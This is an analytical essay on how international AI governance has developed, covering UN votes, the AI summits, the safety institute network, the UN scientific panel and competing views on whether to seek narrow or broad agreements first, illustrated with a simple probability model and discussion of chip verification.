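They may have objected to the wording more than the principle. The resolution covers whole command systems, whereas the Lima statement covers only the decision to use a weapon. The resolution also reaffirms that eliminating nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use, a position few nuclear powers welcome. Still, the vote suggests that governments that accept a rule as national policy or in a bilateral statement don't readily accept it in a body where other countries could build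 on it.

The two votes also fit poorly with the idea that narrow subjects are easier to agree on. Military AI is a much broader subject than nuclear command, yet the resolution on it got 49 more votes. Governments found it easier to support discussion of a broad subject than instructions to nuclear powers on a narrow one.

The Assembly has also kept autonomous weapons on its agenda. In 2025 it opened a second set of talks on them in New York. Klare (2024), in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, describes these talks as an attempt to advance slow-moving negotiations. In October 2026, 163 states supported another resolution on autonomous weapons, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The next month, the CCW conference, which included many of the same governments, could not agree to negotiate.

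### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government held the first international AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and limited it largely to the risks of frontier AI. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Although the summit addressed a narrow set of dangers, it already covered general-purpose models, so later summits needed more authority rather than a wider subject to produce oversight.

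| Summit | Who backed the main text | Main subjects | Promises on frontier safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Frontier risks | Cooperate on research and on understanding the risks |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Propose thresholds for severe risks before the next summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the United States or United Kingdom | Access, jobs, energy use, market concentration and much else | None that were new |
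| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | Seven themes, from skills and science to economic growth | Share voluntary tools and good practice |

The Seoul summit was the high point for safety. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Governments said they would work on thresholds too.

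The French hosts renamed the Paris summit the AI Action Summit, and the final statement's only mention of the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul was that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". The British government refused to sign, partly because it thought the statement said too little about national security. The American government had nearly the opposite complaint. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

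At the Indian government's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, leading AI companies made new voluntary commitments to publish data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. This work is useful, especially in countries where models perform badly in local languages, but it doesn't replace a promise to withhold a dangerous model.

Governments' loss of interest in safety only partly explains this. Far more countries took part in New Delhi than at Bletchley, and many of them have no frontier developers. Their governments reasonably worry more about getting access to AI than about what an American company does in training. Summit organizers who want these governments to sign have to cover their concerns.

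The summits also had no permanent secretariat to defend the original agenda. Each host chose the name, themes and draft text, and did not have to continue its predecessor's unfinished work. In neofunctionalist terms, nobody was in a position to cultivate spillover. The main exception is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. It has its own chair and writing team and has continued through every change of theme, but it only assesses evidence and does not make rules.

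On Schmitter's grid, the summits fit "muddling about", where scope grows while authority shrinks. They had so little authority to begin with that "spill-around", where scope grows and authority stays the same, would also be a fair label.

### The safety institutes

The British and American governments announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. Others followed, and in November 2024 institutes and offices from ten members held the first meeting of an international network in San Francisco. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China.

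The network ran joint tests. In the first, American, British and Singaporean evaluators tested Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone could download, on general knowledge, several languages and its tendency to make things up. A later exercise checked models' safeguards in ten languages, and another studied AI agents, including whether they leaked sensitive data or helped with fraud and cyberattacks. The main purpose was to see whether evaluators in different countries would get comparable results, since small differences in method, such as the wording of a prompt, can change a model's score.

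This work is dull, but it might matter more than the declarations. A future agreement that required models to pass a common test would need evaluators who trusted each other's results, and the same evaluators could test for biological, hacking or loss-of-control risks. The network is building the kind of reusable tools found in the global regimes that widened.

The network has not gained any authority, though. It can't block a release or require a developer to hand over a model. Its members depend on national law or on companies' consent. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, removing the word "safety". The British institute had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the American one had dropped the word too.

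The network may have changed its name partly for political protection. "Measurement" is easier to defend in Washington, where talk of AI safety is unpopular, and a network that only measures gives governments less reason to fear global regulation. Measurement also commits members to less. If an evaluator finds that a model helps beginners make a pathogen, the network has no agreed next step. The joint work has continued without new powers, so this too looks like encapsulation.

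### A UN panel and dialogue without the military

In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, without a vote, that created two AI bodies. One is a scientific panel of 40 independent experts, whose annual summary of the evidence must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other interested groups. The resolution limits both to the non-military domain.

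The agreement was shallower than it looked. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against them, Associated Press' *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026) reports.

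Governments scheduled the first dialogue for July 2026 in Geneva. Under the resolution, its formal product was a summary by the co-chairs, not a negotiated text, so the dialogue required nobody to test or disclose anything. Governments left the harder task of agreeing on "common understandings" to the second dialogue, in New York in 2027. Those understandings would only feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement on digital policy from 2024.

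By November 2026 governments were divided over the process. Russia introduced a draft resolution that affirmed the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI and dealt with support for the panel and dialogue. A committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom objected. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also objected, but mainly on procedural grounds.

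Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft tried to influence another UN process before governments had properly discussed it. The American delegation thought the draft favoured particular technologies. These were objections to the draft, so the vote doesn't mean that 57 countries oppose UN work on AI. But the forum's members disagree even about which meeting should discuss AI, so it is far from being able to inspect a developer.

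### Did any of this lead to oversight of models?

| Talks | What happened to scope | What happened to authority | Place on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW talks on autonomous weapons | Stayed the same | Stayed the same | Encapsulation |
| REAIM summits and General Assembly votes | Grew from autonomous weapons to all military AI and nuclear command | Stayed the same | Spill-around |
| AI summits | Grew | Shrank, from very little | Muddling about |
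| Network of institutes | Stayed roughly the same | Stayed the same | Encapsulation |
| UN panel and dialogue | Added civilian AI to the UN's agenda | Stayed the same | Spill-around |

None of the talks turned into international oversight of general-purpose models. If they had an indirect effect, it was most likely through the promises that companies made in Seoul. The EU's code of practice, written a year later, calls for developers of the riskiest models to have a safety framework much like the one those companies had promised. California's 2025 law requires large frontier developers to publish one. These rules were easier to write because many developers already had such frameworks and had publicly accepted the idea.

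This effect was probably real but modest. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul summit, and the EU had finished negotiating its AI Act by then, although it had not yet written the code. The promises also covered frontier models from the beginning, so they were never narrow in the relevant sense. They are evidence that a voluntary promise about models can become a binding domestic rule about them, but not that a rule about weapons or a discussion of jobs and energy can become one.

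### The wall between military and civilian AI

Like the UN, the EU and the Council of Europe separate military from civilian AI. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI leaves out national defence. Within the UN General Assembly, different committees deal with disarmament and economic development, and governments usually send different officials to each.

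For frontier models, this division makes little technical sense. Defence contractors already partner with the companies that sell chatbots to the public, and the same model may serve both markets. If the scientific panel learned that a popular model behaved unpredictably under pressure, generals would want to know, but the panel has no mandate to advise them. Nor can diplomats discussing military AI ask the panel how reliably a model chooses targets. Functional spillover is supposed to happen when people notice such connections and use them to argue for wider rules, and separate forums make this harder.

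The wall would become more serious if governments ever agreed to limit training, since military data centres would then be an obvious loophole.

For now, merging the military and civilian AI talks would probably do more harm than good. Russia votes against resolutions on military AI but sponsors one on civilian AI. If a single forum covered both, Russia would have more reason to obstruct the whole agenda. Leaving out military AI probably also helped the Assembly create the panel and dialogue without a vote.

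The separation between military and civilian talks also doesn't explain why the civilian talks have gained so little authority. The American government resisted stronger rules in both, so it didn't need the separation to keep them from spreading. It opposed the CCW protocol, the resolution on military AI, the resolution on nuclear command, the appointment of the panel and Russia's civilian draft.

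### One body or many?

These weak forums form what political scientists call a "regime complex", a group of overlapping institutions without a clear hierarchy. Robert Keohane and David Victor argued in 2011 that such a complex could suit climate change better than one comprehensive treaty, because governments could adapt it to different problems and revise its parts separately. Their argument applies fairly well to AI, which also changes quickly and combines many problems.

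When forums overlap, governments can get around a veto in one by negotiating in another. After the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s, Canada and its allies negotiated a ban outside it and finished it in 1997. Norway led a similar effort on cluster munitions, which produced a treaty in 2008. Each treaty has more than 100 members, and the landmine ban discouraged even some countries that stayed out from using mines. Løvold thinks that countries serious about autonomous weapons will now have to negotiate outside the CCW too.

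A network can also survive the loss of one part. The United States refused to sign the declaration in Paris, but the summits continued and it signed in New Delhi. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow could not continue if either country withdrew. A specialised body can also do its job without waiting for agreement on everything else. For example, evaluators from several countries compared test results while their diplomats argued about the word "safety".

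The landmine treaty also shows the drawback of negotiating outside the main forum. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and between December 2025 and February 2026 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons might still create a useful norm without the major military powers, but an agreement on frontier models without the United States and China would leave out nearly all the leading developers.

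Having many forums also helps governments that want to avoid commitments, because they can block a proposal in one and say it belongs in another. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp identify this "forum shopping" as a risk of fragmented AI governance, although they warn that a single central body could be slow and hard to repair if its founders designed it badly. Poorer countries also struggle to attend every forum. Zambia abstained in the November vote because nobody had secured money for developing countries to take part properly in the second dialogue.

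The regimes that gained real authority mostly did so by building up one capable organisation. The Financial Action Task Force kept its reviewers and lists as it added subjects, and the International Atomic Energy Agency kept its inspectors. AI has evaluators in one network, scientists on a UN panel and company promises recorded at a summit in Seoul, but nobody has the job of combining them.

The institutes could give the UN panel their test results, and a future summit could ask companies to report against the thresholds they promised in 2024. Neither step would need a new treaty or a single world AI agency, and both would make the overlap among these bodies more useful. But the institutes couldn't make a developer submit a model, and the United States, which has the most influence over the leading developers, has been the most consistent opponent of international bodies with that power.

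## In what order should AI agreements be sought?

Supporters of broad AI oversight disagree about what governments should do first. Some would start with a small rule that rivals can accept. Others would plan the whole route to a final treaty, start with the most dangerous models, or have countries regulate their own developers before they negotiate. Sceptics would have governments talk without signing anything, or wait for a crisis.

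### Start with what rivals will accept

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, argued for narrow steps just before the September 2026 summit. Kimmel proposed a US-China working group on one or two subjects that would begin with easy exchanges of information and move on to technical and political cooperation. US-China talks often collapse over unrelated disputes, as several did after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, so Kimmel would begin with the subjects most likely to survive such disputes.

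Kimmel asked 13 experts to rate 12 subjects for dialogue by feasibility and value. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six worked on AI safety or in unofficial dialogues. The former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of productive dialogue: nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other six were more optimistic about nearly every subject.

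When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, nuclear risk still scored well, but so did AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons, biosecurity controls on models, and threats from terrorists and other non-state groups. Biosecurity controls have a much stronger technical link to frontier models than nuclear launch does. The survey was small, and Kimmel found the experts through personal contacts and referrals. Still, the former officials' doubts deserve some weight because those officials witnessed the failures firsthand.

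The advice to start with narrow agreements has been tried once. After Biden and Xi met in November 2023, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* recommended seeking early successes, such as a common understanding that only humans can decide to launch nuclear weapons. The two presidents affirmed almost exactly that a year later. This first step was achievable, but it has not yet led to a binding agreement.

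### Plan the whole route

The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would ban the largest training runs, includes a sketch of how the United States and China might get there. They call it a hypothetical scenario "rather than a recommendation". It has six stages:

1. The two leaders renounce certain uses of AI and promise not to launch the first AI-driven cyberattack on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries start tracking chips and funding research on verification.
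2. They open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and warn each other before very large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits on training and test ways to check what chips are doing.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Governments use the time to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. They put the solutions into practice.

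The first stage looks like Kimmel's approach, and Scher and colleagues say the cyberattack promise builds on the 2024 nuclear statement. But they don't rely on that promise to create pressure for a training limit. They also start the chip records early because the later stages can't work without them. The ozone negotiators similarly planned from the start for a second agreement on controls.

The sketch is weakest in the step from the second stage to the third. A government gives up little by warning a rival about a training run, but the treaty would ban runs above 10^24 operations, a level that training for some models had already passed in 2025. It is unclear from the first two stages why either government would accept such a ban, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet.

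Publishing the end goal may also put governments off the first step. Kimmel criticises a similar scenario called Plan A, in which countries declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. China might see such a deal as a covert way to contain it. Kimmel thinks China's nuclear policy is a better parallel, since China appears to be building towards parity before it will negotiate limits.

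### Start with frontier models

Judit Bayer, a Hungarian legal scholar, would also keep the first agreement narrow, but by limiting it to the single goal of preventing a global catastrophe. *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) calls this starting point "level zero". The agreement wouldn't mention human rights or jobs, because governments disagree about those. Almost every government would lose if an AI system escaped human control, and Bayer thinks governments will feel they give up less by compromising because the danger seems distant.

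Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* describes the body that would carry this out. States, companies, researchers and civil society would all have seats. Its main power would be over application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which other software uses a model. Providers of powerful models would register their APIs, and the organisation could remove those that broke its rules. Bayer accepts that developers could get around this with unregistered APIs or closed systems. API controls would also do little about models that a company uses only internally or that anyone can download and run.

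Bayer's proposed mandate starts narrow, but Bayer expects the organisation to add branches on subjects such as ethics, human rights and data governance. That could worry governments that joined because these subjects were missing. But the plan depends much less on spillover than a nuclear rule does, because it would cover frontier models from the beginning. Even if the mandate never widened, the organisation could still do its main job, provided members gave it enough authority.

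*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes a similar argument about domestic policy. Ball doubts that a general regime for all AI is possible yet, and would begin with frontier developers because they are few and new dangers are likely to appear in their models first. Ball also expects these developers' safety practices to become a benchmark for the rest of the industry. Governance would then spread from the most advanced systems to ordinary ones, the reverse of the usual narrow-first account.

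Britain has proposed a broad agreement of this kind. In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to broker a global AI deal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker. In late November Burnham named the deal the Manchester Compact and set out four aims, listed in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

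- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The compact would cover models because of their general capability. Its authority is much less certain, since the G20 works by consensus and its declarations aren't legally binding. The first aim may also be beyond what developers can promise. Britain's own AI Security Institute says current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. If those standards are specific enough to test, they could matter more than the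 declaration.

### Regulate at home first

Belfield would begin with national law. Developers would first notify their government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually need permission. An international agency would grow out of the network of safety institutes. It would start with joint tests of models, then monitor whether countries met common standards, and later try out inspections of data centres. A chip agreement would follow, beginning with a registry that gives each advanced chip its own identity.

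The ozone talks are a good precedent for adopting domestic rules before seeking international agreements, because national limits on CFCs had already given American companies a reason to support international limits. Officials also learn how to examine AI developers by enforcing domestic rules, and a government can hardly give a rival government reliable reports on companies it doesn't supervise itself.

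In September 2024, Belfield expected the safety institutes and AI summits to carry out much of the second step. Since then the institutes' network has dropped "safety" from its name, and the summits have moved on to other subjects. Belfield also warned that building these institutions might take years or decades.

The British government will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This is understandable because most leading developers are American or Chinese, and a British law might drive investment elsewhere. But Britain will be asking other governments to hold developers to standards that it hasn't made binding at home, which probably weakens its case.

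### Talk without signing, or wait

R Street wants the American and Chinese governments to discuss shared concerns and set up crisis channels, but warns that productive talks can "drift into binding constraints". It is predicting a spillover that it doesn't want. The record should ease that concern somewhat, because most talks about AI have come nowhere near producing a binding constraint.

R Street objects to signing because AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, which inspectors could measure and which roughly matches military strength. Computing power is the nearest substitute, but it becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. R Street also wants more engineers and scientists in the talks. It complains that China sent diplomats to the earlier round, and it considers the US Treasury, which is leading the new one, unsuited to setting technical norms for AI.

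Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that broad agreements made in advance are nearly impossible. The United States can regulate its own developers without foreign help, and neither it nor China wants outsiders near its most valuable models. Other countries have little to bargain with. Governments also keep changing their minds about how important AI is. When they do, senior politicians take over from technical officials and reopen the compromises those officials reached. Leicht's example is the EU's AI Act, which nearly failed after AI became a prominent political issue.

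Leicht therefore expects narrow agreements that respond to events, such as an AI-assisted attack or an arms race that has become too expensive. R Street treats the Washington Naval Treaty as a warning, but Leicht sees it as an encouraging precedent because it came only once Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. Leicht wants experts to prepare short proposals that leaders could adopt individually at a crisis meeting, even if they reject the others.

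The events of 2026 fit this fairly well. Washington and Beijing revived their AI talks after models showed alarming hacking abilities, and the presidents made the important decisions. But an agreement that needs inspections requires more than a text drafted in advance. Verification of data-centre computing may need about five years of serious work, and Scher and colleagues warn that it will get harder as chips spread. If governments wait for a crisis before starting that work, they may only be able to reach agreements they can't verify.

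### When does starting narrow pay?

A simple model helps to show what the disagreement depends on. Let *n* be the chance that governments reach a narrow deal, and *s* the chance that it then widens into a broad deal in time. Let *c* be the chance of a broad deal if the narrow attempt fails, and *d* the chance of one if governments seek it directly. Starting narrow makes a broad deal more likely if

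*n* × *s* + (1 − *n*) × *c* > *d*.

If, purely for illustration, *n* = 0.6, *c* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.10, the route through failure contributes 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. The route through success must then contribute more than 0.08 for the total to exceed *d*, so *s* must exceed 0.08 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.13.

| Change to the example | *s* must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| Direct route is less promising (*d* = 0.05) | 0.05 |
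| Direct route is more promising (*d* = 0.20) | 0.30 |
| Narrow deal is harder to reach (*n* = 0.3) | 0.22 |
| Failed narrow attempt does no harm (*c* = 0.10) | 0.10 |

In the last row, *s* only has to exceed *d*. This is true whenever *c* equals *d*, whatever *n* is. The main question is therefore whether governments with a narrow deal are more likely to reach a broad one than governments that go straight for it. The order makes no difference if narrow deals have no effect, and starting narrow is worse if they crowd out broader ones, however easy the first step is.

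The easiest narrow deal may also be a poor choice. Suppose a rule on nuclear launch has a 90% chance of success but only a 2% chance of widening. With *c* still at 0.05, it gives a 2.3% chance of a broad deal. An agreement to test models for biological risks, with a 30% chance of success and a 30% chance of widening, would give 12.5%, which is more than the direct route's 10%. These figures are invented too, but they show why diplomats who care about broad oversight shouldn't choose subjects by feasibility alone.

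So far, a narrow deal has had no value in the model unless it widens. Suppose instead that a narrow deal that never widens is worth a tenth as much as a broad one. In the original example, *s* then only has to exceed about 0.04 for starting narrow to be better. If such a deal is worth more than about 13% as much as a broad one, starting narrow is better even with no chance of widening.

But governments that fail to get a broad deal can often still try for a narrow one. If their chance of getting it is still 60%, *s* must exceed about 0.14, roughly the original threshold. The narrow deal's own value is thus a strong reason to start with it only if failing to get a broad deal would make a narrow one much harder to get. After the Baruch Plan failed in 1946, governments took more than a decade to set up even modest nuclear inspections, although the Cold War was probably a bigger cause of the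 delay than the plan's failure.

In the model's terms, Leicht's view is that *d* is close to zero today but could jump after a crisis. R Street would reject the model's goal, since it considers a binding broad deal undesirable. A better estimate of *s* would not persuade either of them, and part of this dispute is about what governments should want.

### Would a narrow deal widen in time?

The value of *s* depends heavily on the words "in time" in its definition. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this length now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold in a year and a thousandfold in three. The table compares this pace with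 some of the delays between narrower and wider rules.

| Gap | Length | Doublings at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| From FATF's work on drug money to terrorist financing | 12 years | 40 |
| From the biological to the chemical weapons convention | 21 years | 70 |
| From the partial to the comprehensive test ban | 33 years | 110 |
| From the EU's draft rules on AI uses to a deal on rules for models | 2 years 8 months | 9 |
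| From China's rules on algorithms to its rules on generative AI | 16 months | 4 |

Progress is very unlikely to stay fast enough for 40 doublings in 12 years, but the trend itself looks solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the task lengths themselves were less certain.

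Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam finds that extrapolations from METR's results overstate the length of task that AI can reliably complete there by a factor of 33 to 41. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world figures grow more slowly than the extrapolations predict. This is a serious objection to using METR's numbers to forecast what AI can do in an office, but it is a weaker defence of slow diplomacy. If the true doubling time were a full year, the length of task AI can complete would still grow about 4,000-fold in the 12 years FATF took to add terrorist financing to its original mandate.

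Some forecasters expect the decisive period to be much shorter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that AI will probably reach the level of a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows it down. At that level, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without it. The most bullish of these forecasters had previously given only even odds of this before 2029, so the forecast could easily change again. If it is right, the Manchester Compact would have to take effect almost as soon as governments agreed on it.

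Time changes the result of the model considerably. Suppose that half of all narrow deals would eventually widen, and that half of those would do so within 12 years, at a steady rate. The chance that a deal has widened after *T* years is then

*s* = 0.5 × (1 − 2^(−*T*/12)).

After three years this gives about 0.08, which is too low for starting narrow to be the better choice in the original example. It passes 0.13 only after about five and a half years. These assumptions are fairly generous, given how rarely narrow organisations broaden.

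However, governments don't usually widen agreements at a steady rate. FATF had existed for about 12 years when the September 11 attacks happened, and it adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks. To widen that quickly after a similar shock, a narrow AI agreement would need trained staff and tested methods already in place.

### Designing an agreement that can grow

Governments can decide how hard an agreement will be to change after a shock, even though they can't control when the shock arrives. Organisations with open-ended mandates tend to expand their scope faster, but rivals would probably refuse to agree to such a mandate.

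Governments might accept a treaty with a fixed purpose and flexible methods. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body could change definitions and detailed rules, including those on training thresholds, unless an Executive Council vetoed the change. Changing the treaty's purpose or governing structure would require the council's consensus. The ozone treaty makes a similar distinction between adjustments and amendments. This seems a sensible compromise for AI, since a training threshold can go out of date in months. But governments would be agreeing to rules without knowing how strict they would become.

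Review dates are easier to accept because they commit members only to a meeting. Scher and colleagues would hold a conference every three years, but they accept that the interval may need to be shorter. At the current rate measured by METR, the length of tasks AI can complete would double ten times in three years. Reviews of the Biological Weapons Convention have mostly produced voluntary measures. The 1995 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved more, probably because the treaty's extension was at stake. A deadline with real consequences gives members more bargaining power, but it can also end the agreement, as happened when New START expired.

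Governments could go further by agreeing now to an automatic trigger, under which inspections would begin if independent evaluators found that a model gives beginners substantial help with making a pathogen. Leaders who think this unlikely might readily accept the duty, which is close to Bayer's argument about distant risks. But someone has to decide whether the event has happened, and a government that no longer likes the agreement can dispute the test. The record offers little guidance, because in the global regimes that widened, governments decided on each expansion when the issue arose.

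Ball notes that many thresholds based on training computation would not have caught the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from training after the main run. Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, so that the rules covered all its systems and its internal practices. That would also make it harder to escape a threshold by dividing up training or updating a model gradually. Governments would still have to decide which companies to include in an international agreement.

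Building reusable inspection tools seems the safest choice, because they would help under almost any of the proposed orders. In one proposal Belfield describes, an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the chip's work. Governments could first use such checks to monitor large training runs at home, then offer the checks to a rival as evidence.

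These tools also need a permanent staff to maintain them between summits. Burnham has offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise, which might give the Manchester Compact part of a secretariat at little cost. But some governments may not trust tests by an institute that answers to British ministers. An international staff would avoid that problem but could still lack power. In the draft treaty, a surprise inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Each could presumably block an inspection of its own sites, although both would also gather intelligence independently.

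### Starting with few members

An agreement can also start with few members and strict demands. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, call this "sequential construction". Countries that want deep cooperation set a high standard first, and others join later. Large groups that start together often settle for whatever their reluctant members will accept.

Suppose that three countries want rules with a strictness of 9 out of 10 and three want a strictness of 3. If all six have to agree at the start, they will probably end up near 3. If the strict three begin alone at 9, and relaxing the rules requires everyone's consent, the others must join at 9 or stay out. Starting with the strict countries works if membership is valuable enough to make the others join. Downs and colleagues tested their argument for this strategy on the history of the European Union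 and 20 environmental agreements.

Gilligan (2004) replied that broad membership doesn't always make an agreement shallow. The International Monetary Fund opened in 1946 with 39 members, about 89% of the world's market economies. The Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989 with only 29 countries and the European Community, but they accounted for 82% of the world's CFC consumption. Gilligan argues that the trade-off between breadth and depth arises when all members must adopt the same level of policy. If obligations can differ, an agreement can include reluctant members without weakening what the others must do.

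Even an agreement that starts well may weaken as it admits more members. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* finds that the world trade system, whose members generally decide by consensus, had less effect on trade as more countries joined. Early members may have had more to gain from trading with each other, but the finding is still a reason for founders to settle the strict rules before admitting others.

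How much frontier development an AI agreement covers matters more than how many members it has. An agreement between the United States and China could cover nearly all the leading developers, but neither country currently wants the strict rules that sequential construction requires of its founders. A group of willing middle powers could agree on stricter rules and apply them to models sold in their markets, but it would have little control over how American and Chinese companies train those models.

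A mixed group of countries could be easier to form if its members took on different obligations. Countries with frontier developers could accept inspections, chip-making countries could keep records of sales, and the rest could require safety tests before public agencies buy a model. The last two groups could start without waiting for the United States and China to accept inspections. But much of the chip industry depends on American technology and companies, so even the sales records would be seriously incomplete without American help.
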